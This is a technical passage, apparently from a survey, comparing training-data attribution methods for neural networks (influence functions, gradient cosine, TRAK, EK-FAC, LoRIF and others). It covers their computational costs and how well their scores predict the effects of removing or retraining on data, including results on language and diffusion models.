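For this reason, *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the proximal Bregman response rather than an approximation to ordinary influence. The formula is exact for a very small $\epsilon$, but estimating the effect of removing a whole sample still involves a linear extrapolation.

Setting the Hessian to the identity drops the first term of the same objective, so the parameters shift by $\epsilon g_z/\lambda$, as they do under heavy damping. The dot product thus estimates what happens when the network can change its other predictions without penalty, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian adds that penalty. *Steering by Influence* makes a similar comparison and describes the correction as favouring influence on a specific concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

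Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates on five networks. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response, and of −0.51 to 0.58 with retraining from the existing parameters. The individual figures are imprecise because the tests removed only 20 samples per network, but the estimates matched the proximal Bregman response better on every network.

They also found that more damping makes the linear approximation and the solver more accurate but moves the response further from real retraining. Weight decay reduced every source of mismatch, in line with the results on Iris. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between mismatch and depth. In a small two-layer transformer, the largest source of mismatch was stopping training before convergence.

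Klochkov and Liu used the response to check LiSSA on two ImageNet classifiers, with 25 training images and 500 test images. For some training images, LiSSA's estimates closely matched the response, and for others both were too close to zero to compare. For the rest, both were large but differed, probably because the image moved the parameters too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

If an influence estimate matches the proximal Bregman response, the program has solved the intended equation, but the estimate may still not predict what would have happened if the sample had never been in the training set. Bae and colleagues argue that the response is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled samples. Retraining is still the relevant test for questions about removing a sample.

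### Newton steps in convex models

In convex models, where every local minimum is a global one, the error of the influence formula can be derived mathematically. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) compares influence functions with a single Newton step. To predict the effect of removing a set of samples, both methods sum the gradients of the removed samples and multiply the sum by an inverse Hessian. Influence functions use the Hessian of the loss on all the data, while the Newton step uses the Hessian of the loss on the remaining samples.

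Suppose the total curvature in some direction is 10 and one sample supplies 8 of it. The influence function divides that sample's gradient by 10. Removing the sample leaves a curvature of 2, so the Newton step divides by 2 and predicts a shift five times as large, which is exactly right if the loss is quadratic.

Earlier guarantees for both methods required the loss to curve strongly everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins need this only near the end of the Newton step. They then work out the errors for logistic regression with $n$ samples, $d$ normally distributed features and a random set of $k$ removed samples, where $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step is

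$$\frac{kd}{n^2}$$

and the average distance between the two predictions is

$$\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}$$

When the number of features $d$ is much larger than the number of removed samples $k$, this distance is much larger than the Newton step's error, so it nearly equals the influence function's error. With 100 features and one removed sample, the distance is about ten times the Newton step's error. This holds for the worst choice of samples as well as for a random one.

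The influence function can still be accurate in absolute terms. Removing $k$ random samples shifts the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $(k+d)/n$, which is tiny when $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$. The approximation becomes poor when the number of parameters or removed samples approaches the size of the dataset. Neural networks often have more parameters than training samples, but their training losses are not convex, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The theorem is more relevant to methods like TRAK that replace the network with a logistic regression.

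The Newton step needs a new inverse for every set of removed samples, and its predictions for individual samples do not add up to its prediction for the group. Influence functions avoid both problems. They tend to predict changes that are too small, but this matters less for the LDS. Removing a random half of the data roughly halves the total curvature in every direction, so the influence function underestimates the effects of removing different halves by a similar factor, which hardly changes how those effects rank.

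## How the scores are computed and what the shortcut saves

Ordinary training uses only the average gradient of each batch. Attribution needs a separate gradient for every training sample, so it usually requires its own pass over the training data. The steps below compute gradient cosine, with the differences in K-FAC and TrackStar noted at each step. The comparison is based partly on the account of TrackStar in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source attribution library.

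1. Choose a checkpoint, the layers to include and the loss. For a chat model, the loss usually covers only the tokens of the answer. K-FAC applies only to layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix. TrackStar can also use the state of the optimiser at that checkpoint.
2. Run each training sample through the model and compute the gradient of its loss. K-FAC needs extra passes over the training data, or part of it, to estimate its two matrices per layer. TrackStar can divide each entry of the gradient by the square root of Adam's running average of that entry's square.
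3. Multiply the gradient by a random matrix to compress it. K-FAC usually keeps the gradient at full length. TrackStar compresses it too, then whitens it with its second-moment matrix.
4. Divide the result by its length. TrackStar does this too, but ordinary K-FAC scores skip it.
5. Save the vector to disk. TrackStar also saves its matrix. Programs that use K-FAC usually save only the curvature estimate and recompute the training gradients for new queries.
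6. Process the query in the same way. With K-FAC, this is where the program multiplies the query's gradient by the damped inverse.
7. Take the dot product of the query's vector with every training vector and sort the results.

Step 4 cancels any constant factor in a sample's gradient, so the cosine is the same whether the loss is summed or averaged over a text's tokens. Switching between the two does change the dot product with a training text, by a factor that depends on that text's length.

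### Compressing the gradients

A gradient of a model with one billion parameters takes up 4 GB at four bytes per number, so the gradients of one million training samples take up 4 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces the total to about 16 GB, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

The error from random projection is usually small. If two gradients have length one and are nearly perpendicular, projecting them to $k$ numbers typically changes their dot product by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 when $k = 4{,}096$. This may change the order of samples with close cosines, but not of samples whose cosines differ by much more than that.

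A single random matrix for the whole model would be far too large. In the example it would have about four trillion entries. Programs therefore compress each layer separately, with one small matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. The layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of the error signal $\delta_t$ times the input $a_t$, so the program can compress both before multiplying them:

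$$P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_t\delta_t a_t^\top\Big)P_{\text{in}}^\top=\sum_t(P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}a_t)^\top$$

The right-hand side can be computed without the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing the gradient to a 16-by-16 matrix takes two projection matrices with 131,072 entries in total, while a single projection matrix would need 4.3 billion. Using two matrices can be less accurate than using one for the same number of stored values, because the entries of the combined projection are not independent.

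Real stores are often larger than the 16 GB in the example because every layer gets its own compressed block. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) stored about 2.5 MB for each of 232,585 text sequences, or 575 GB in total, although their model, GPT-2, has only 124 million parameters.

### Where the time goes

Li and colleagues timed the gradient dot product and LoGRA using stores of the same size. LoGRA estimates the curvature from projected gradients, much as TRAK does. The table combines their preparation times for LoGRA with the scoring times for both methods on a single H200 graphics processor.

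| | GPT-2 | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 233,000 | 2.2 million |
| Computing and storing gradients | 23.5 minutes | 67.5 hours |
| Fitting the curvature | 13 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Queries | 487 | 1,000 |
| Scoring without curvature | 210 seconds | 781 seconds |
| Scoring with curvature | 211 seconds | 782 seconds |

Leaving out the curvature saves about a third of the preparation time for GPT-2, but only about 0.3% for the larger model and dataset. It saves almost nothing on scoring. In a separate breakdown for GPT-2, loading gradients from disk took 96% of LoGRA's scoring time, and the plain dot product has to load the same number of gradients.

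EK-FAC was far slower, taking seven hours to prepare on GPT-2 and 20 hours to score the same 487 queries. The gap is mainly due to compression, since EK-FAC recomputed the training gradients and compared them at full length. The curvature correction is not the main cause, because LoGRA also corrects for curvature and needed only 211 seconds. Gradient cosine with full-length gradients would also have to recompute the training gradients for new queries.

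The number of queries therefore matters more than the choice between the identity and a compressed curvature estimate. Suppose someone sends ten batches of 1,000 queries to OLMo-3-7B at different times. If the gradients are stored, computing them takes 67.5 hours and scoring all ten batches takes about two hours. Otherwise, each batch requires a new pass over the training data, for a total of about 675 hours if each pass takes as long as the first.

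Storing the training gradients has little benefit for a single batch of queries known in advance. Quirke and colleagues also offer a streaming mode, which compares each training gradient with the queries as soon as it is computed and keeps only the scores. This needs little disk space and no compression. They also describe a compromise that uses stored, compressed gradients to find the most promising samples, then ranks those again with full gradients.

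The shortcut saves more memory than time. According to Quirke and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC need about five times as much memory as the model itself, although a program can spread this over several processors. Methods that estimate the curvature from compressed gradients need a square matrix for each layer, which gradient cosine avoids. The size of this matrix limits how long the compressed gradients can be. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the matrix takes up more than 80 GB even if the gradient is compressed to one sixteenth of its length.

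Quirke and colleagues timed gradient cosine, TrackStar, EK-FAC and MAGIC from start to finish on Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They used one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, one query and training texts of 512 tokens, and increased the number of training tokens a thousandfold. They plot the times as curves, alongside the time taken to train the model on the same tokens, but don't list the numbers. Because the test uses only one query, each method's time includes all of its preparation, and the results don't show the time saved by reusing stored data for later queries.

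Unlike the other three methods, MAGIC differentiates through the entire training run to calculate how the query's final loss depends on the weight of each training sample. It needs the intermediate states of that run, so it can't score the original training data of a model released only as a final checkpoint. Quirke and colleagues describe a version that takes only a few times as much computation as ordinary training. The extra computation can make the scores more accurate. The software page for EleutherAI's *Bergson* reports an LDS of 0.931 for MAGIC and 0.156 for gradient cosine on a fine-tuned GPT-2.

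### How projection, layers and adapters change the ranking

Projecting gradients to a few thousand numbers barely changes how gradient cosine ranks samples. *Influcoder* compares rankings from full and projected gradients of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For individual queries, the average rank correlation was 0.955 with 8,192 numbers and 0.974 with 65,536. For rankings by average score over all queries, the correlations were 0.980 and 0.991. Larger models needed larger projections for the same agreement.

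The choice of layers can matter much more. Dot products and squared lengths add up over layers, so the cosine for a set of layers $S$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell\in S}g_{q,\ell}^\top g_{z,\ell}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\ell\in S}\|g_{q,\ell}\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\ell\in S}\|g_{z,\ell}\|^2}}$$

A layer with large gradients affects the score more than one with small gradients. Developers often leave out the word embeddings and the output layer, and *Influcoder* omits them because their gradients are noisy.

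*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, compared selecting layers with projecting the whole gradient, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 988 pairs of prompts and answers. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each pair, and gradient cosine was used to identify the original among five candidates with similar wording. Accuracy was 99.3% with the full gradient, about 99.4% with random projections, and about 99.8% with a selection of weight matrices containing less than 5% of the parameters.

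That lead is about five pairs out of 988, and the search had picked the matrices for their accuracy on this same task. A harder version of the task kept the paraphrased prompt but replaced the answer with one the model wrote. The full gradient then found the original 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, and random projections did no better. The best selection of matrices reached about 36%.

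The thesis also shows that projection can take longer than the comparison it is meant to speed up. Computing the cosines for the paraphrased pairs took about four hours without projection and 927 hours with it. Hinterleitner estimated that saving the projected gradients for reuse would have cut the 927 hours to about 308. The projections were unusually large, at 11.8 million and 58.8 million numbers per gradient, so these timings are not evidence against projecting to a few thousand. Hinterleitner avoided storing full gradients by saving only the dot products for each weight matrix, which are enough to compute the cosine for any selection of matrices with the formula above.

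Restricting the gradient to LoRA adapters shortens it in another way. The adapters add a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and adapters of rank 16, the gradient has 131,072 entries instead of 16.8 million. The adapter gradients follow from the full one by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_B L=(\nabla_W L)A^\top,\qquad\nabla_A L=B^\top\nabla_W L$$

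New adapters usually start with a random $A$ and a $B$ of zeros, so their gradient is at first a one-sided random projection of the full gradient. After fine-tuning, $A$ and $B$ have adapted to the data, so the adapter gradients emphasise the directions that fine-tuning used. These gradients cover every parameter that changed if the developer trained only the adapters, but they leave out most of the directions in which the model could have changed if the developer trained all of it.

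The rankings can then differ considerably. *Influcoder* leaves a method called IProX out of its comparison because IProX's full-gradient scores matched the LoRA scores too poorly. Part of the mismatch may instead come from the smaller substitute model that IProX uses to estimate its scores.

### Imitating the ranking with an encoder

*Influcoder* avoids computing most of the gradients. It computes LoRA gradient cosines for a few thousand samples, then trains an encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector, so that the cosines between its vectors reproduce the ranking given by the gradient cosines. Scoring a new training sample then takes one pass through the encoder. With gradients from Qwen3-4B used to train the encoder, this was 35 times as fast as LoGRA on the same model and 18 times as fast as LoGRA on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Including the time spent training the encoder,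 it took less total time than LoGRA on the smaller model after about 25,000 samples.

In a search for 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations, the encoder took 126 seconds, plus 247 seconds of preparation, and gradient cosine took 1,373 seconds. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian for LoRA gradients, took 5,037 seconds, but LESS took almost as long without using an inverse Hessian. Implementation details therefore affect these times as much as computing the curvature does. The encoder found the toxic examples about as well as gradient cosine did. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.646, compared with 0.631 for gradient cosine (a perfect ranking gives 1).

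However, the encoder learns the ranking only for text like its training material. One encoder trained on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, had a rank correlation with gradient cosine of 0.60 on other samples from Dolly but 0.06 on web pages from FineWeb.

Agreement with the full gradient cosine is not evidence of agreement with true influence. A projection or encoder that reproduced the cosine perfectly would also reproduce every error caused by leaving out the curvature, and *Influcoder* acknowledges that its scores omit the inverse Hessian. In Hinterleitner's harder test, agreement was a poor guide even to retrieval. Scores from the attention layers' query matrices were less similar to the full-gradient scores than those from the value matrices (an average of 0.30 against 0.62), but they retrieved the original more often (25.5% of the time against 19.8%).

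### Cheaper storage for curvature-corrected scores

Two methods from 2026 greatly reduce the storage needed for gradients in scores that include curvature. LoRIF treats each layer's compressed gradient as a matrix and approximates it by the product of two thin matrices. In GPT-2, a layer's gradient compressed to a 384 by 96 matrix has 36,864 values, but a column of 384 and a row of 96 need only 480. Such a pair captures only about a third of the gradient's squared length in GPT-2. Li and colleagues found the saving still worthwhile because the freed space allows a larger projection.

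LoRIF also avoids the large curvature matrix by keeping only the $r$ steepest directions $v_k$, with curvatures $\mu_k$. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$g_q^\top g_z-\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\lambda}(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)$$

This is the gradient dot product minus a correction for the steep directions. With $r=0$ it is the plain dot product.

On GPT-2, the most accurate version of LoRIF had an LDS of 0.343, compared with 0.312 for LoGRA and 0.394 for EK-FAC. It took six hours to prepare and scored the 487 queries in under five minutes, whereas EK-FAC needed 20 hours. On OLMo-3-7B, a smaller version used one twentieth of LoGRA's storage and cut scoring time from 782 seconds to 36. To test accuracy on this model, Li and colleagues took one training step on the top-ranked samples and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. It rose by 0.50% with the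 smaller version of LoRIF and 0.55% with LoGRA. A larger version of LoRIF reached 0.99% with less than half of LoGRA's storage.

Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduce each stored number to its sign. Their method whitens the gradient with EK-FAC and finds the directions in which the whitened training gradients vary most. For each weight matrix, it then saves one bit per direction and a single number for the overall scale. With 2,048 directions per matrix, a training sample takes up 29 KB instead of 2.1 GB (at two bytes per number) for a model with one billion parameters, and 116 KB instead of 62 GB for a model with 32 billion.

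On GPT-2, this method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per sample than LoGRA, LoRIF and another compression method had with 1,536 KB. For larger models, Heo and colleagues measured agreement with EK-FAC instead of LDS, because retraining would have taken too much computation. Their GPT-2 results give some support for this substitution, though they cover only one small model: methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC on the top 20 samples also tended to have a higher LDS (a rank correlation of 0.95 over 28 configurations).

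One-bit storage also requires the matrices that select the directions, which take up 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model regardless of how many samples are stored. One million samples add only about 116 GB, so the method suits very large training sets best.

Both methods require the gradient pass. On one B200 processor, Heo and colleagues needed 0.247 seconds per sample to build the gradient store for the largest model, or about 69 hours for a million samples. Finding the directions from gradients already on disk added 18 minutes.

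## How well the scores predict the effect of removing training samples

Testing how well a score predicts the effect of removing data requires removing data and training again. Researchers do this in two ways, and which score predicts better depends on the method. The gradient dot product often beats influence functions when researchers take a finished model and train it a little further without one sample. If they instead retrain from scratch on random halves of the data, scores that include the curvature usually do better, often by a wide margin.

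### Further training from the final model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the final parameters without the training code or the earlier checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* argues that in this situation nobody can measure what a sample contributed during training, because nobody can go back and leave it out. What they can measure is how sensitive the finished model is to that sample. The paper proposes further training as the standard for this. Starting from the final parameters, the experimenter trains for $T$ more steps on the full dataset $D$, and separately for $T$ more steps without sample $z$. If $\theta_T(D,\xi)$ denotes the resulting parameters when the samples arrive in the random order $\xi$, the effect of $z$ on the query is

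$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[L(q,\theta_T(D\setminus z,\xi))-L(q,\theta_T(D,\xi))\big]$$

Subtracting the second loss corrects for the change that further training causes on its own. Averaging over $\xi$ removes the effect of any particular shuffle.

The experiments follow this definition with two practical changes. To leave out a sample, the researchers subtracted $1/n$ of its loss from the loss on every batch. This roughly cancels the sample's normal weight and removes the effect of which batch it would have been in. They also replaced the full-data run with the average of all the leave-one-out runs, because on some datasets the full-data run left a bias that drifted from epoch to epoch.

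| Dataset | Model | Samples left out | Training runs | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Strength (table, regression) | Two hidden layers of 128 units | 100 | 10,000 | 500 epochs |
| Energy Efficiency (table, regression) | Same | 100 | 10,000 | 500 epochs |
| FICO (table, credit risk) | Same | 100 | 10,000 | 200 epochs |
| Folktables (table, income) | Same | 100 | 10,000 | 25 epochs |
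| CIFAR-10 (images) | ResNet-9 | 50 | 5,000 | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 (film reviews, sentiment) | BERT | 50 | 5,000 | 1 epoch |

Each left-out sample required 100 runs, one for each random order. The queries were 100 test samples per dataset, except in the two regression tasks, which used the whole test set. The runs for BERT, a small language model by current standards, took about 1,000 GPU hours.

To check the standard itself, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels among the left-out samples and trained for one more epoch. On SST-2, the measured effects separated flipped from unflipped samples almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. The area was 0.758 on FICO and 0.627 on Folktables.

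For each query, the paper compares the measured effects of leaving out training samples with the scores that an attribution method gives those samples. It measures agreement by the cosine between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they are proportional. Unlike a rank correlation, this cosine depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order. It is separate from gradient cosine, which is one of the attribution methods being tested.

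The gradient dot product started with some of the highest agreement of any method, but its agreement declined with further training, at a rate that varied by dataset. Gradient cosine followed the same pattern, usually with slightly lower agreement. Agreement for influence scores computed with LiSSA and conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, held steady or rose, but never reached the dot product's peak during the runs. Conjugate gradient eventually overtook the first-order scores on Folktables, after their agreement had declined, but stayed below them on FICO.

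EK-FAC did worse than LiSSA on three of the tabular datasets and as well as or better than LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2. LiSSA with the exact Hessian did consistently worse than LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. TRAK, restricted to a single trained model, did not approximate further training well on any dataset.

DataInf is an influence method that includes an inverse Hessian, but it behaved like the identity substitution. Its curve followed the dot product's, and the two sets of scores typically had a cosine above 0.95. The DataInf formula is a dot product with a separate weight for each layer, minus a correction for curvature. The close match suggests that the correction was tiny.

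Agreement was much lower for all methods on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. For nearly every SST-2 query, the same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest measured effects and the other 48 effects were close to zero, so agreement depends almost entirely on whether a method singles out those two. On CIFAR-10, many effects were large and positive and few were large and negative. The distribution of gradient cosines resembled this pattern more than the distribution of dot products did.

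The broad pattern held when the researchers varied the test in several ways. They got similar curves when they used rank correlation instead of the cosine. When they used the Adam optimiser for the further training, the first-order scores on Folktables peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start, and the solver-based influence scores on the two regression tasks peaked and then fell.

### Why the dot product starts high and decays

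The single-step derivation predicts this pattern. The dot product is correct to first order after one step, but it weights all directions equally, which becomes less accurate as the parameters converge along steep directions and keep moving along flat ones.

The earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 100 and 1 and a step size of 0.005, shows how fast this happens. For the same gradient, the flat parameter has moved 4.9 times as far as the steep one after 10 steps, 39 times as far after 100 steps and 99 times as far after 1,000 steps. The dot product assumes a ratio of 1 throughout, and the undamped influence function assumes 100. For a query gradient of $(3,1)$ and training gradients in random directions, each score agrees with the true effect as follows.

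| Further steps | Gradient dot product | Influence, damping 10 | Influence, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 21 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each amount of damping suits a particular length of training. The extremes are the dot product, which suits very short runs, and the undamped influence function, which suits very long ones. Single-model TRAK uses no damping, which may be one reason it failed in these tests.

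In this example the influence function's prediction eventually becomes exact, but in the experiments it was never as accurate as the dot product at its best. One likely reason is that a network's loss, unlike the example's, isn't exactly quadratic. The dot product only has to describe the first few steps, while the original gradients are still accurate. By the time curvature matters, the parameters have moved further and the curvature may have changed. The paper gives a similar interpretation, that influence functions are a better long-range approximation but may not be especially accurate at any distance.

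Too little damping probably made the influence functions look worse than they had to. The researchers used 0.01 for LiSSA and conjugate gradient, and found that agreement rose as they increased it. The rule of thumb that sets damping to about $1/(\eta T)$ also suggests a larger value. With the step size of 0.03 used on the regression tasks, damping of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,300 steps. With the step size of 0.0001 used on FICO and Folktables, it corresponds to a million steps, far more than the tests ran. A larger value might have removed much of the dot product's early lead, and *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* suggests using damping to move between the two kinds of score.

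The dot product outperforms gradient cosine for a simpler reason, which is that further training on a sample has a larger effect when the sample's gradient is longer. Cosine divides by that length, and nothing in the derivation calls for doing so.

### Noise in single-sample retraining

The same paper also reports retraining from scratch after leaving single samples out of the two regression datasets. Every gradient-based score was nearly uncorrelated with the measured effects. This matches Bae and colleagues' result, which had little to do with how accurately the Hessian was estimated.

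Chance differences between training runs add to the problem, and they affect single-sample tests far more than tests on halves of the data. Suppose the effects of individual samples on the query's loss have a standard deviation of $\delta$. Across random halves of a dataset of $n$ samples, the summed effects have a standard deviation of about $\delta\sqrt{n}/2$. The noise from the random starting point and data order is about the same size in both tests, so the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is about $n/4$ times higher in single-sample tests.

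For a dataset of 5,000 samples, that is a factor of 1,250. If noise and signal are equal in the test on halves, then by the formula of Vary and colleagues, averaging over 100 seeds would still shrink a perfect correlation in the single-sample test to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+1250/100}}\approx0.27$$

A score with a true correlation of 0.3 would have a measured correlation of 0.08. A near-zero result from single-sample retraining therefore can't show that one score is worse than another.

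Further training avoids most of this noise. All runs start from the same parameters, and the runs for different left-out samples use the same set of data orders, so much of the randomness cancels when the experimenter subtracts one loss from another. Averaging over the data orders removes more of it. Agreement between the scores and the measured effects rose with the number of orders in every case, particularly for the first-order scores, although most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders.

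However, further training is a narrower test, because the final parameters already reflect the sample that the experimenter leaves out, and a short run removes only a little of what the model learned from it. A high score doesn't show that a method can predict what a model would be like if it had never seen the sample.

### How sums penalise the cosine

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from tests on random halves of the training data, adds up a method's scores over each half. This puts gradient cosine at a disadvantage that depends on how much the gradients vary in length.

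Suppose the dot product predicts removal perfectly, the cosines average to zero, and a gradient's length $\ell$ has no connection with its direction. The correlation between sums of cosines and sums of dot products over random subsets is then

$$\frac{\text{mean}(\ell)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(\ell^2)}}$$

If all gradients have the same length, this value is 1 and normalisation does no harm. If a tenth of the samples have gradients of length 1 and the rest have gradients of length 0.01, it is 0.34. In the second case, the model already fits nine tenths of the samples almost perfectly. Removing one of these has hardly any effect, yet its cosine can be as large as any other sample's. The top of the ranking for a single query might still be useful, but the sum of the scores is mostly noise.

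Classifiers that fit nearly all of their training data are close to the second case, while diffusion models, which generate images, are probably closer to the first. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to an image, at up to 1,000 noise levels called timesteps. It can never predict the noise exactly, so every training image keeps a substantial loss and a gradient of reasonable length.

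### Diffusion models

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, ran the most useful comparison for the identity substitution. Their dot product, gradient cosine and TRAK scores all use gradients of the same loss at the final checkpoint, each compressed to 32,768 numbers. TRAK here is the dot product with the damped inverse of the gradients' second-moment matrix placed between the two gradients, so any difference between the two scores is the effect of that curvature estimate. They also tested a version of relative influence that uses the same matrix and then normalises, so it serves as a curvature-corrected cosine.

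They used five image collections, and the table below covers four. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and CIFAR-2 is a subset of 5,000 photographs of cars and horses. ArtBench-2 has 5,000 paintings in two styles, and ArtBench-5 has 12,500 in five. For the CIFAR collections they trained a model with 35.7 million parameters from scratch, and for the paintings they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA adapters of 25.5 million parameters. They drew 64 random halves of each collection and trained three models on each half, which made 192 models per collection. The table gives the LDS with gradients averaged over 100 timesteps, for 1,000 held-out images and 1,000 generated images.

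| Queries | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | TRAK | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, held out | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.236 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-2, generated | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, held out | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 0.107 |
| ArtBench-2, held out | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| ArtBench-2, generated | 0.102 | 0.107 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
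| ArtBench-5, held out | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| ArtBench-5, generated | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.195 | 0.196 |

Normalising the gradients made almost no difference, with or without curvature, which fits the idea that gradient lengths vary little in diffusion models. Including curvature made a large difference everywhere. It roughly doubled the LDS on the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models and multiplied it by four or five on CIFAR-2. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the first-order scores were barely distinguishable from zero.

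Noisy gradients don't explain why the first-order scores are weak on CIFAR. When Zheng and colleagues used 100 timesteps instead of 10, TRAK's LDS on held-out CIFAR-2 images rose from 0.114 to 0.236, but the dot product's stayed at about 0.051. On ArtBench-2, the same change raised the dot product's LDS from 0.077 to 0.160. Adding earlier checkpoints helped little. TracIn with four checkpoints reached 0.055 on held-out CIFAR-2 images and 0.178 on ArtBench-2.

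On held-out CIFAR images, gradient cosine did worse than two similarity scores that don't use the model being studied. The cosine between raw pixel values had an LDS of 0.079 on CIFAR-2 and 0.027 on CIFAR-10. Similarity computed with CLIP, a separate model that turns images into vectors describing their content, had an LDS of 0.085 and 0.034. On ArtBench-2, gradient cosine did better than both pixel similarity (0.026) and CLIP similarity (0.086).

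*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on CelebA, a collection of faces, with a model of 118.8 million parameters. On held-out faces, the dot product had an LDS of 0.038, gradient cosine 0.037 and TRAK 0.113. The paper's own method, which compares small patches of the query with patches of the training images and does not use the model, reached 0.169 on the same faces. So on small image collections like these, a good LDS does not prove that a method's scores reflect anything about a particular model.

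The choice of function to differentiate affects the scores, as curvature does. Zheng and colleagues also propose D-TRAK, which keeps TRAK's formula but takes gradients of the squared length of the model's noise prediction. This function is neither the training loss nor the loss that the test measures, so the change has no theoretical justification, but it raised the LDS on held-out CIFAR-2 images from 0.236 to 0.337. This may be because the gradient of the usual loss is multiplied by the model's error in predicting the noise, and that error is largely random late in training. Charpiat and colleagues gave much the same reason for using gradients of the output when labels are noisy.

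### EK-FAC on diffusion models

TRAK's second-moment matrix is a fairly crude estimate of curvature. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) derived the Gauss-Newton Hessian for the diffusion loss and approximated it with EK-FAC. They tested it on generated images, again with models retrained on random halves of the data. They did not test the gradient dot product or gradient cosine, but their results can be compared indirectly with those of Zheng and colleagues because both studies tested TRAK and CLIP similarity.

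They also measured the highest score an attribution method could reach. For each half of the data, they trained one extra model and used its loss on the query as the prediction. An attribution method would get the same score if it exactly predicted the loss of one retrained model. This score is still below 1 because a single run differs from the average over several.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
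|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| TRAK, default damping | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| TRAK, best damping | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.098 |
| D-TRAK, default damping | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| D-TRAK, best damping | 0.209 | 0.154 | 0.138 |
| EK-FAC, default damping | 0.262 | 0.204 | 0.160 |
| EK-FAC, best damping | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.169 |
| One retrained model | 0.503 | 0.412 | 0.213 |

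EK-FAC had more than twice TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10. On ArtBench its LDS was within 0.044 of the retrained model's, so its low score there is due more to the randomness of training than to the method. This randomness may also explain some of the low scores in other papers that don't measure a retrained model's LDS.

Whether TRAK is useful depends on its damping value. With the default value, it scored 0.013 on CIFAR-2, lower than the dot product scored on generated images in Zheng and colleagues' test. Finding the best value requires an LDS benchmark with hundreds of retrained models, and someone who can retrain that many has little need for an attribution method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that tuned damping also greatly improved Zheng and colleagues' results. The gap between TRAK and the dot product in the earlier table is therefore closer to the best TRAK can do than to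 what a user would get on a first attempt. EK-FAC's scores barely depended on the damping value as long as it was small enough.

On CIFAR-2, estimating the curvature with plain K-FAC gave a score of 0.206, and correcting the eigenvalues raised it to 0.267. Replacing the targets sampled from the model with the actual ones, as the empirical Fisher does, lowered it only to 0.252. TRAK also uses the actual targets but scored 0.103, so most of its shortfall must come from something else, possibly the low rank of its matrix or the random projection.

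In a second test, they removed the images with the highest scores for each query and retrained. Removing 10% of CIFAR-2 raised the query's loss by 0.0044 when the images were selected by EK-FAC score, 0.0031 when selected by TRAK score and 0.0022 when selected at random, with standard errors of 0.0005 to 0.0006. The highest-ranked images thus include some that matter, although removing random images had half the effect of removing those selected by EK-FAC score.

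The signs of the scores were less reliable. EK-FAC predicted that removing a random half of the data would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as it would raise it, but the loss nearly always rose. The LDS doesn't measure this error because it compares only the order of the subsets. Someone who reads a negative score as proof that an image is harmful would often be wrong, even with the most accurate method in the table.

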